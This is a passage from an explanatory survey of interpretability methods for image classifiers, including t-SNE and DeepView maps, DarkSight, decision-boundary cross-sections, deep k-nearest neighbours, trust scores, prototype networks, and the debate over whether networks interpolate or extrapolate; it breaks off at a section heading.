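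Their measure of class separation was the neighbourhood hit. For each point, it is the share of the six nearest points in the plot that belong to the same class, and the score for the plot is the average over all points. Ten equally common classes scattered at random would score about 10%. The fully connected networks gave these results:

| Dataset | Values plotted | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
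| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer before training | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer after training | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer before training | 20.94% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer after training | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer after training | 67% |

Training clearly moved the classes further apart, and on SVHN the last layer separated them better than the first. But on MNIST, a network with random weights scored almost 84%, because handwritten digits form clusters even as raw pixels. A tidy plot of a trained network is therefore weak evidence of learning unless there is a plot from before training to compare it with.

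A point's position often indicated whether the network had misclassified the image. In the plot for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, most errors lay in a crowded zone in the middle where the classes overlapped. Among the SVHN training images, however, two 7s lay beside the cluster of 1s, although the network labelled them correctly. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the last layer had overfitted, learning to classify these two images correctly despite their poor representation. Alternatively, t-SNE may have misplaced them, and the plot doesn't show which explanation is right.

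The researchers got their best result on SVHN, where each digit unexpectedly formed two clusters instead of one. When they looked at the images, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They guessed that this difference made the task harder for no benefit, so they converted every image to an outline of its edges, which removes the difference, and trained the networks again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one, and the double clusters disappeared.

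The plot led to a successful prediction, which most such plots do not. However, the edge filter also removes colour and shading, so the gain may not come entirely from removing the light and dark backgrounds. The experiment also changed the inputs and retrained the network, so it did not test an intervention on the original network.

t-SNE plots also leave the space between clusters blank, so they do not show how the network would classify an input that fell there or where the boundaries between classes lie.

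### How DeepView fills in the blank space

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, in *DeepView*, published a method in 2020 for colouring in the whole plane. Its output-based distance works as follows. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image *x*. The difference between two such lists *p* and *q* is their Jensen-Shannon distance,

d_JS(*p*, *q*) = √([KL(*p*‖*m*) + KL(*q*‖*m*)] / 2),

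where *m* is the average of the two lists and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is 0 for identical lists and about 0.83 for two lists that are each certain of a different class.

Comparing only the outputs for the two images would miss whatever lies between them. Suppose the network is certain that two images are ships, but a half-and-half blend of them gets the label "car" with equal certainty. The two outputs are identical, so their distance is 0, even though the images lie on opposite sides of a region for cars. DeepView therefore blends one image into the other in *n* small steps and adds up the changes on the way:

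d(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σ [(1 − λ) d_JS(*f*(*p*ᵢ₋₁), *f*(*p*ᵢ)) + λ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁‖],

where *p*ᵢ = (1 − *i*/*n*)*x* + (*i*/*n*)*y*. In the ship example, the changes in output now add up to at least 1.67, before multiplying by 1 − λ. The second term adds up to λ times the ordinary distance between the pixels of the two images. Without it, images that the network treats identically would all fall on one point. Schulz and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept 0.65, the largest that did not noticeably worsen the map.

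This distance uses only inputs and outputs, so rescaling the hidden units cannot change it. That removes one of the main objections to raw activations. A smaller weakness is that the program always measures along the straight line between two images, although in theory the distance follows the shortest path. A small pocket of another class on that line makes the images look far apart, even if a slight detour would avoid the pocket.

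UMAP then uses these distances to place the images on a plane, with the faults that any UMAP plot has. To colour the plane, the program lays a fine grid over it and generates an image for every grid point *r*:

*g*(*r*) = Σ (*w*ᵢ(*r*)/σᵢ) θᵢ / Σ (*w*ᵢ(*r*)/σᵢ).

The θᵢ are anchor images, which the program fits so that the image generated at each plotted image's position is close to the original. The weight *w*ᵢ(*r*) increases as *r* gets closer to the position of anchor *i*, so the generated image is a blend to which nearby anchors contribute most. Finally, the program runs the network on each generated image and colours the grid point according to the label, with the intensity set by the network's confidence.

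The colour at each grid point shows the class the network actually assigned to a single generated image. Countless other images could equally belong at that point, and the network might label some of them differently.

### How accurate the DeepView maps were

Schulz and colleagues mapped two networks. They plotted 300 test images for ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 600 for a four-layer convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They scored the maps in several ways.

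| Score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest points on the map give the network's label, using pixel distance | 18.3% | 66.1% |
| The same, using the DeepView distance | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| Generated image gets the same label as the real one, for images used to fit the inverse map | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| The same, for images not used to fit it | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The jump from 18.3% to 96.3% is partly circular. The distance from an image to its neighbours already includes the network's output for that image, so images with the same label should end up together. The score shows that UMAP kept this information when it flattened the distances, but it isn't evidence that the map can predict an answer, because placing a new image on the map requires running the network on it first.

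The last row is the fairest test of the colours. On CIFAR-10, the colour was wrong for about one in six held-out images. There were only 90 of these images (30% of the 300), so the true error rate could easily be several points higher or lower. A reader can trust the map close to the plotted images, but a boundary drawn through empty space is a rough guess.

The maps were useful for finding strange behaviour. Schulz and colleagues added one adversarial example (an image altered slightly to make the network mislabel it) to the CIFAR-10 images. On the map it sat in a small patch of another class, surrounded by the region for ships. They then generated images along a path through this area. Four of them looked much alike, and all looked like ships to a person, but the network labelled them ship (100% confidence), car (66%), car (100%) and ship (99%). Another generated image looked like a bird,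 but the network labelled it a ship with complete confidence.

These were generated images rather than photographs, and those closest to the adversarial example must contain much of its alteration. The pocket certainly exists, since the network classified those images that way. Its size on the map means little, because UMAP does not preserve areas.

The researchers planted a backdoor in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. They added a small pattern to some training images of one class and changed their label to another, so the network learned to give the second label to images with the pattern. Accuracy on clean images was still 90%, which would not arouse suspicion. But on the map, some of the trousers lay unexpectedly close to the bags. Images generated from that area showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network labelled as trousers with full confidence.

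Here the map revealed a rule that could not be seen from the network's accuracy. The case was easy, though, because the researchers knew about the backdoor and had put 20 images with the pattern among the 600. Someone checking an unfamiliar network may have no such images, and the map would then show nothing unusual.

### Training the map and a simple classifier together

*Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called DarkSight. "Dark knowledge" is the information in the probabilities a network gives to the classes it does not choose. For example, a network might give one image a probability of 0.95 for cat and 0.03 for dog, and another image 0.95 for cat and 0.03 for airplane. Both images get the same label with the same confidence, but the second prediction is odder.

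DarkSight gives every image a position *y* on the plane and, at the same time, trains a very simple classifier that sees only *y*. The simple classifier places a bell-shaped hill on the plane for each class. Its probability for class *k* at position *y* is

P(*k*|*y*) = *c*ₖ*t*ₖ(*y*) / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*t*ⱼ(*y*),

where *t*ₖ(*y*) is the height of hill *k* at that position and *c*ₖ is how common the class is. Training moves the images and reshapes the hills until these probabilities match the network's own as closely as possible. An image that the network considers equally likely to be a bird or a plane ends up where those two hills, weighted by *c*ₖ, have the same height.

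On 10,000 images from each dataset, the simple classifier gave the same label as the network 99.9% of the time for MNIST, 99.7% for CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But training had adjusted each of these images' two coordinates to fit the network's output, so the figures measure how well a plane can store those outputs. As with DeepView, one must run the network on a new image before placing it on the map.

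DarkSight's map makes doubtful cases easy to see. Xu and colleagues found that it put confident answers near the centres of clusters and uncertain ones farther out, whereas t-SNE scattered uncertain images throughout its clusters. On CIFAR-10, 38 images that the network could not clearly assign to bird or plane formed a curve between the two clusters in DarkSight's map, with the probabilities changing smoothly along it. The t-SNE plots packed the same images into a small area, where they were hard to notice. However, when the researchers applied t-SNE to the network's probabilities, the very nearest neighbours on the plot had more similar probabilities than they did with DarkSight.

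Distances between DarkSight clusters are still an imperfect guide to which classes the network confuses. Clusters that touched tended to represent classes that the network confused, but clusters that were close without touching sometimes did not.

Xu and colleagues also used the map to decide which of the network's answers to discard. They estimated the density of points around each image on the map and discarded answers in sparse areas, where the network's list of probabilities was unusual, which raised its accuracy on the remaining images. On CIFAR-10, this worked better than estimating density from the full lists of probabilities, so the reduction to two dimensions seems to have helped.

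DarkSight uses only the network's probabilities, so it can show which answers are unusual but not what caused them. Looking at the images can suggest a cause. For example, several 2s that the network misclassified as 7s lay close together on the map, and they had a long top stroke and no curl at the bottom. Testing whether the stroke or the missing curl was responsible would require altering the digits and running the network again.

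### Measuring the boundary where it lies

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, object to projecting decision boundaries onto a plane at all. A projection can put distant points in the same place, it distorts the distances between the rest, and it cannot be inverted to recover the original space. DeepView only partly answers the last objection, because it generates a single image for each grid point out of the many that could correspond to it. The other two objections apply to DeepView in full.

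They instead measured the boundary in the original pixel space, around 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks had labelled correctly, ten from each class. From each image, they measured the distance to the boundary in up to 50 directions at right angles to one another, chosen because the boundary is close in those directions. They did the same in random directions between them. They also measured curvature, meaning how sharply the boundary bends and whether it bulges towards the image or away from it. Ordinary ReLU networks have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at creases, so for the curvature measurements they trained networks with smooth units.

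They compared two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, and trained each in two ways, ordinary and adversarial. Adversarial training includes deliberately altered images so that the network learns to keep its label when the input changes slightly.

The training method affected the decision boundary much more than the architecture did. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, while the two architectures gave similar results when trained in the same way. Accuracy was a poor guide to how far images were from the boundary. The ordinary network classified 95.25% of unaltered images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 90.83%. After a change of length 0.25 toward the nearest boundary, these figures fell to 1.91% and 79.93%. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of that length is about one step on the usual 256-step brightness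 scale.

The claim about architecture is based on narrower evidence than the claim about training. Both architectures belong to the same family, and Paiton and colleagues used only one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network. They trained five copies for MNIST, which differed little from one another.

They also found that the boundary stays close in many directions at once, and that the distance to it grows slowly and smoothly as one includes more directions. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. The pocket of cars in the DeepView map looks small and isolated, but it may be part of a region that extends a long way in directions the map leaves out. Nobody has measured this for the ResNet-20 network in that map.

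### Cutting a plane through the pixels

Paiton and colleagues draw cross-sections of pixel space. They choose a flat plane that passes through a test image and colour each point by the network's label. Each point on the plane is exactly one image, and distances on the plane are true distances in pixel space. But the plane has only two of the 3,072 dimensions, so a boundary that does not cross it will not appear, however close it is.

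Using many planes reduces this problem. At the US Food and Drug Administration, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues took this approach in *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (2024), studying networks that classify chest X-rays by the patient's sex, race, age group or COVID status. Each plane passed through three X-rays from patients who matched in all four respects, so the researchers knew which label to expect there. They made 50 planes for each of 16 patient groups and measured the share of each plane that the network assigned to each label.

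For every task, one label took up far more than its share of the map, even though the networks performed about equally well on both labels in the test data. When the researchers tried the networks on patients from groups missing from the training data, such as other age groups, the networks gave the favoured label too often, for example by calling too many patients COVID negative.

This is the strongest evidence from any of these maps that geometry can help predict how a network will behave on new data, because the new patients differed systematically from those used to draw the planes. However, it predicts only a general tendency and does not identify which patients the network will get wrong. The evidence also comes from one kind of network and one collection of X-rays.

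### Telling two networks apart

Suppose the loop network and the thick-pen network from earlier give the same probabilities for every familiar scan, and we want to know which rule each one uses before any thin-pen scans arrive. DarkSight wouldn't help, because identical probabilities lead to the same map. Plots of the hidden layers would probably differ, but they often differ even between two networks that follow the same rule, because training started from different random weights. DeepView is more likely to help, since it also runs each network on blends of scans, where the two rules may disagree. But a blend of an 8 and a 3 changes the strokes and the loops together, so it would be hard to tell which of them mattered.

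A cross-section can test directly whether the network depends on thick strokes. We take a scan of an 8, a copy with thinner strokes and a copy with gaps in both loops, and colour the plane through all three by the label the network assigns. If the label changes between the scan and the thin copy but not between the scan and the broken copy, the network depends on thick strokes, at least for this scan. However, we could only choose that plane because we already suspected that stroke thickness mattered. With house numbers, nobody seems to have suspected that the backgrounds mattered until Rauber and colleagues saw two clusters for every digit.

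## Explaining a decision by its nearest training examples

Rauber and colleagues could make sense of the double clusters of house numbers only by looking at the images in them. One can examine a single decision the same way, by looking at the training images whose representations lie closest to that of the new image. This needs no flat map, because a computer can measure distances in the full representation space. The neighbours' labels also give a rough check on the network's answer. If the network labels a scanned digit as a 3 but nearly all of its neighbours are 8s, something is probably wrong.

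### Counting the neighbours that disagree

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, turned this check into a method that works on any trained classifier without retraining it. They ran all the training inputs through the network and stored their representations in every layer. For a new input *x*, the method finds the *k* training inputs nearest to it in each layer, by cosine distance. It then takes each candidate label *j* in turn and counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

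α(*x*, *j*) = Σ over layers (number of the *k* neighbours whose label is not *j*).

A count of 30 means little until one knows what is normal. Papernot and McDaniel therefore kept a calibration set of labelled images out of training, and counted for each one the neighbours that disagreed with its correct label. The support for label *j* is the share of calibration images that did no better:

*p*ⱼ(*x*) = share of calibration images whose count is at least α(*x*, *j*).

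The method's answer is the label with the largest *p*, and that *p* is the answer's credibility. A second score, called confidence, is 1 minus the second-largest *p*.

Suppose we apply this to the digit classifier, with 75 neighbours in each of its three layers and 750 calibration scans. Of the 225 neighbours of a new scan, 195 are 3s, 20 are 8s and 10 are 5s.

| Candidate label | Neighbours that disagree | Calibration scans with at least as many | *p* |
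|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 300 | 40% |
| 8 | 205 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 215 | 3 | 0.4% |

The answer is 3, with a credibility of 40% and a confidence of 99.2%. The credibility means that 40% of the ordinary scans used for calibration had no more support for their correct label than this scan has for a 3. It is not the probability that the answer is right. If new scans come from the same source as the calibration scans, a user who rejects every answer with a credibility below 10% can expect to reject no more than about a tenth of them.

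Papernot and McDaniel tested the method in 2018 on small convolutional networks for MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration images. Replacing the networks' answers with the neighbours' hardly changed the accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB. They then gave the digit networks images unlike their training data, and compared the average credibility with the average probability the network assigned to its answer.

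| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Credibility | Network's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters A to J | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was clearly low on unfamiliar images, as it should be. But the table overstates its advantage over the networks' own probabilities, because the two scores use different scales. On familiar test images, the probabilities were almost always above 80%, while credibility was often much lower, especially on SVHN. A fairer comparison would set a threshold for each score that rejects the same share of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images each threshold rejects.

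The scores were also useful for finding mistakes in the data. When Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images with high credibility for a label other than the official one, they found several where the official label was wrong or doubtful, including a 4 labelled as a 9.

Because the method lists neighbours separately for each layer, it can also show roughly where an error arises. The neighbours of adversarial traffic signs had more varied labels in the early layers than those of ordinary signs, and converged on the wrong class in later layers. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that checking every layer would make such attacks hard to hide. But in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin (2019) reported an attack on the distances in all layers together that cut the method's accuracy from 98.83% to zero.

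### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, used the distances themselves instead of counting labels. Their trust score for an answer is

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, usually after discarding a fraction of the examples in the sparsest areas, which may be outliers. The score is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. If these distances are 3.0 and 2.0, the score is 1.5. If the classifier had predicted the other class, the score would be 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. A score below 1 is a warning, because another class is nearer than the predicted one.

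Multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the ratio. But rescaling a single ReLU, as in the earlier example with training inputs A and B, can change a score from 1.33 to 0.67 without changing the network's outputs.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, given enough data and reasonably well-behaved classes, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees with it when the score is low. A high score does not guarantee that the answer is right, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where two classes overlap, and these mistakes cannot be detected from the score.

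In the experiments, the trust score distinguished right from wrong answers better than the classifiers' own confidence on five benchmark datasets with few dimensions. It did much worse on images, with little or no improvement for convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and an essentially negative result on CIFAR-100. Neither the choice of layer nor using PCA to reduce a layer of 128 or 512 units to 20 dimensions made much difference. The score's advantage also shrank as a classifier became more accurate. A possible reason is that the late layers of a good network already separate the classes along the readout's decision boundaries, so the distances mostly repeat information already in the network's scores.

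*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) computes a score from both an input's neighbourhood and the classifier's output. In one experiment, this combined score was generally lower than the original confidence for misclassified cases, and the drop was largest in crowded regions. The classifier was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, so the result provides little evidence about deep networks.

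### Neighbours of a tissue sample

Explanations of this kind suit medicine, since a doctor can compare a new case with old ones. Amato, Calderaro and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Learning in Histopathological Image Classification*, built a classifier that labels microscope images of breast tumours as benign or malignant according to their nearest neighbours. They used the 7,909 images of the BreakHis dataset, taken from 82 patients at four magnifications.

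A ResNet152 network, already trained on everyday photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. A single linear layer then reduces these to 512. Amato and colleagues trained only this layer, using metric learning, which adjusts a representation until its distances carry a chosen meaning. Each training step compares an image (the anchor *a*) with one of the same class (*p*) and one of the other class (*n*). The loss is

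loss = max(0, d(*a*, *p*) − d(*a*, *n*) + *m*),

where *m* is a margin set in advance. If *p* is 2.0 from the anchor and *n* is 3.0 away, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0 and nothing changes. A margin of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.5, and training pulls *p* closer or pushes *n* away.

To classify a new image, the system takes a vote among its nearest training images in the 512 dimensions. It uses UMAP only to display the result. Arbitrary scales are also much less of a concern in this design, because stretching one of the 512 coordinates would change the neighbours and could change the answers.

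Amato and colleagues calculated the share of each patient's images that the system classified correctly, then averaged those shares across patients. No patient's images appeared in both the training and test data. The system reached 88.90% accuracy, against 75% when they removed the linear layer and searched for neighbours among the 2,048 original numbers. The best earlier method they compared reached 88.40%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. Classifying images by their neighbours therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task, although some less transparent methods did better when the researchers trained a separate classifier for each magnification.

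The training images form two clusters on the UMAP plot, as the loss was designed to make them do. The test images fall into the same two clusters, which is better evidence that the network can separate the classes. But the misclassified test images lie inside the wrong cluster, and nothing on the plot distinguishes them from the correctly classified images around them. Changing the number of neighbours from 3 to 21 altered the accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that most votes were nearly unanimous. If the votes on the misclassified images were too, a doctor would see a wrong answer with nearly all the nearest examples supporting it.

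The plot was more informative about patient 15687B, whose images were spread over both clusters and mostly misclassified. The classification of this patient and two others changed between training runs, depending on which patients were in the training data. With a different set of past patients, the doctor would have seen a different answer, supported by different examples.

Amato and colleagues also gave the system images of colorectal polyps and of other tissue from two unrelated datasets. The system labels any image benign or malignant, because every image has nearest neighbours, but the unrelated images landed far from both breast clusters on the plot, so a user could see that their labels were meaningless. However, distances in a UMAP plot are a poor basis for such a warning. The distances in the 512 dimensions, which the system already computes, would be a better one.

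*Toward reliable computer-aided brain tumor diagnosis* (2026) shows that nearest neighbours are still competitive as the last step of a neural network classifier. Pandurangan, Gowri and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 7,023 MRI images showing three kinds of tumour or none, then compared four ways of classifying an image from the network's 256-unit penultimate layer. On held-out images, a vote among the five nearest neighbours was right 96.58% of the time, compared with 93.67% for the network's own output.

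The vote did less well as a measure of confidence. The usual test is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which here is the chance that a scan of a given class gets a higher score for that class than a scan of another class does. In five-fold cross-validation, where each image serves once as test data, the vote had the highest accuracy of the four methods, 96.10%, but the lowest AUC, 99.14%. A support vector machine, which draws the border with the widest margin between classes, had an AUC of 99.59%. The gap is small, but its cause applies to any vote of this kind. In four of the five folds the best number of neighbours was three, so the score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and thousands of scans tied. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors avoids most of these ties by counting 75 neighbours in each of several layers.

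The reported accuracy may be too high. Pandurangan and colleagues divided the data by image, keeping the classes in proportion. If the collections contain several slices of the same brain, a test slice's nearest neighbour could be another slice from the same patient. Amato and colleagues warn that such overlap artificially raises accuracy in their own field. To explain decisions, the brain tumour study used heat maps of the regions that influenced the network, although the nearest neighbours were also available.

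### What the neighbours have in common

A list of neighbours shows which cases the network treats alike, but not which property makes them alike. Papernot and McDaniel ran into this problem when they examined a well-known mistake by a ResNet classifier, which labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had linked the mistake to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images in the last hidden layer and found seven black and three white basketball players. Many of the images also showed a ball in the air, and the players often wore white and had their arms raised, as in the photograph.

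The search covered only images of the predicted class, so it was bound to return basketball pictures. These suggested possible reasons for the prediction but gave no way to choose between them. Papernot and McDaniel then cropped the photograph to remove the ball. The prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours all showed white tennis players on green backgrounds. This is decent evidence that the ball mattered, but the crop also changed the framing, and the experiment does not rule out skin colour as a further cause, as they acknowledge. Erasing only the ball would have been a cleaner test.

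Sometimes the property that matters is one that people cannot see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with prototype networks, which label an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. The network they studied, ProtoPNet, compares every patch of a bird photograph with prototypes, each of which is the representation of a patch from some training image. The similarity between a patch *z* and a prototype *p* is

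*s* = log[(‖*z* − *p*‖ + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*‖ + ε)],

where ε is a small positive number, so the score rises as the distance falls. The network adds up weighted similarities to choose the species, and it can show the user the matching patches: this head looks like that head.

In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a bird photo, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with very high similarity. They tried to change where one of the five best-matching prototypes matched in each of 200 correctly classified images, and succeeded for 99.5% of the images with one network and 93% with another.

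Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment involved no attacker. They saved the training photographs of half of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. People hardly notice the difference. One of the resulting networks classified 80.19% of test images correctly when the images of the same species were compressed, but only 44.75% when none were. Without the compression, the similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes also fell sharply, and other prototypes took their place. The network had been relying on traces of compression, while its explanations showed the user pairs of similar-looking bird parts.

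The brain tumour data could have the same problem. All 2,000 normal scans came from one public collection and all 5,023 tumour scans from two others, so a network could recognise a normal scan partly by traces of its source. Pandurangan and colleagues argue that their contrast enhancement evened out the image quality. Looking at neighbours would not show whether the network relies on those traces, because a normal scan's normal neighbours all come from the same collection either way.

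Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They also tried adversarial training, which cut the success of the stomach trick from 99.5% to 34% but lowered the network's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing randomly chosen training images of every species avoided such a large drop, with an accuracy of 76.32% on uncompressed images. It made the similarity scores less erratic but did not fix them completely, and somebody has to suspect compression before they can train against it.

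Another reply is that these systems use the examples to reach their decisions. When a vote among neighbours decides the answer, as in the breast tumour system, the list of neighbours accurately describes the last step, whereas neighbours listed beside an ordinary classifier only describe where a point lies. ProtoPNet also computes its answer from the similarities it displays. This reply settles little, because in the compression experiment the network did use the displayed scores, and a person would still have misunderstood why they were high.

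Amato and colleagues leave it to the expert viewing the images to decide what the similarity means, and concede that the ResNet152 part of their system cannot be interpreted. They trained their layer only on the labels "benign" and "malignant", so the loss does not reward placing benign tumours of the same kind near each other. A pathologist might notice when a tumour's neighbours are of a different kind. Hoffmann and colleagues are less optimistic about medical images in general, because people are not naturally equipped to spot an error in a scan the way anyone can see that a bird's stomach is not a head.

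## Distance to the training data and the dispute over interpolation

Explaining a decision by similar training examples makes most sense if the network interpolates, meaning that it handles a new input by filling in between examples it has already seen. If it extrapolates, extending its rule beyond those examples, the nearest ones may be a poor guide to its answer. Critics of deep learning have long argued that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. In 2021, three researchers at Facebook AI Research replied that networks almost always extrapolate. Much of the dispute that followed was about how to define the two terms.

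### Inside and outside the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined both words using the convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and also contains the straight line between any two of its own points. On a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point *z* is in the hull of the training points *x*₁ to *x*_N exactly when it is a weighted average of them:

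*z* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*_N*x*_N, where no weight *a* is negative and the weights add up to 1.

On this definition, a network interpolates when the input is inside the hull or on its surface, and extrapolates otherwise. (Many papers also use "interpolation" for a network that fits its training data perfectly, which is a different matter.)

Suppose three training scans lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) in the penultimate layer of the digit classifier. A new scan at (1, 1) is half of the first plus a quarter of each of the others, so it is inside their convex hull. A scan at (3, 3) is outside, because its coordinates add up to 6, while those of any weighted average of the three add up to at most 4. A point is outside the hull whenever it lies farther out than every training point in some direction. A space with hundreds of dimensions has so many directions that almost any new point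 lies farther out than every training point in at least one of them.

A computer can check whether suitable weights exist without constructing the hull. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, did this for 109 datasets of numerical tables and three standard classifiers, none of them a deep network. All three classifiers did better on test points inside the hull than outside it. For the random forest, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside. They also noted that a point just outside the hull might be easier to classify than one inside it but far from any training example.

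### Why new images fall outside

Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that they attribute to Bárány and Füredi (1988). It concerns *N* training points drawn at random, uniformly, from a ball in *d* dimensions. As they quote it, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls in the hull behaves as follows when *d* grows:

- it tends to 1 if *N* > 2^(*d*/2) / *d*
- it tends to 0 if *N* < 2^(*d*/2) / *d*

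For 16 dimensions, the formula gives 2⁸/16, or 16 training points. For 128 dimensions, it gives 2⁶⁴/128 = 2⁵⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, which is about 140 billion times as many as the million ImageNet photographs used in the paper's tests.

The first half of the theorem, as quoted, can't be right. The chance that a new point falls in the hull equals the average share of the ball's volume that the hull fills, and *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) shows that the hull comes to fill the ball only if the number of points grows faster than exponentially. The case of 16 dimensions already looks suspicious, because 16 points there always lie on a flat surface with no volume, where a new point has no chance of landing. The threshold also depends on the shape, and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that an exponential number of points is enough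 for a cube. The mistake does not weaken the argument, because interpolation in a ball needs even more data than Balestriero and colleagues thought.

The tests on real data matter more, because images are not random points in a ball. Balestriero and colleagues reduced test images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet to fewer pixels, either by cropping a patch from the centre or by shrinking the whole image. The share of test images in the convex hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of pixels increased, and was negligible well before the full image size.

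They then looked at representations, using a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 activations. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these activations at random and measured the share of test images in the hull.

| Images | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding activations can only lower these shares, because any weights that work for all 512 activations also work for a subset of them. The shares for the full layer therefore can't exceed those in the last column, which is enough to answer the question for at least CIFAR and ImageNet. However, only the ImageNet row compares test images with the kind of images the network was trained on. The other two rows show where MNIST and CIFAR images fall in a space the network learned from different images.

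Balestriero and colleagues concluded that networks in use are extrapolating. They argued that the hull cannot explain when networks generalize, because networks are often accurate outside it, and they called for a better geometric definition of interpolation. They also anticipated the objection that images have a low intrinsic dimension. In a simulation, they drew points from a line bent through many dimensions, and the number of training points needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the line passed through. The exception was points in a flat four-dimensional subspace, where extra dimensions made no difference.

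### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted these facts but argued that the hull gives the wrong answer for a bent line. In his example, two neurons have bell-shaped responses to a position *z* on a line, with peaks at different places. The training set has two positions, and every test position lies between them and is therefore in their hull. The responses could be, for example, exp(−*z*²) and exp(−(*z* − 1)²).

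| Position *z* | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 (test) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 (training) | 0.37 | 1.00 |

In the plane of the two activations, the convex hull of the training set is the line segment from (1.00, 0.37) to (0.37, 1.00), whose midpoint is (0.68, 0.68). The test point maps to (0.78, 0.78), which is not on this segment, and neither does any other input between 0 and 1 map onto it. Predicting at these inputs is therefore interpolation on the original line but extrapolation in the activation plane.

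Bonnasse-Gahot then looked for such a hidden space in trained networks. He used multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) with three hidden layers and convolutional networks of three depths, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each network, the last layer before the output had 128 units. He trained autoencoders to reproduce the 128 activations through a middle layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units.

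To find out how many units the middle layer needed, he froze the original network and replaced the 128 activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, from which the output layer then predicted the label. If the middle layer is too narrow, the reconstruction loses information that the output layer needs, and accuracy drops. The autoencoder was trained without labels, so it could not learn to compensate. He first tried the method on artificial data whose intrinsic dimension he had set, and accuracy recovered once the middle layer had that many units.

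On the real images, 8 units, and sometimes only 4, gave the same accuracy as the original 128. More accurate networks needed fewer units. In these reduced spaces, almost all the test images were in the convex hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating by Balestriero and colleagues' own definition.

Swapping in the reconstruction intervenes on the network, and it is good evidence that the reduced coordinates keep what the decision needs. But part of the result follows from the number of classes. With ten classes, the label depends only on the nine differences between one score and the others, and each difference is measured along a fixed direction in the 128-unit layer. Nine coordinates are therefore enough to reproduce every label, however complicated the activations are. Needing 8 is not very surprising, though needing only 4 is more informative. Equal accuracy also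 doesn't guarantee equal labels, since the original and altered networks could make their mistakes on different images.

The two sides' measurements hardly conflict. Both found that most test images are in the convex hull of the training data when there are ten or fewer coordinates, and that the share falls quickly as more are added. They disagree about which coordinates should be used to decide whether a network is interpolating.

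### Hull membership depends on the coordinates

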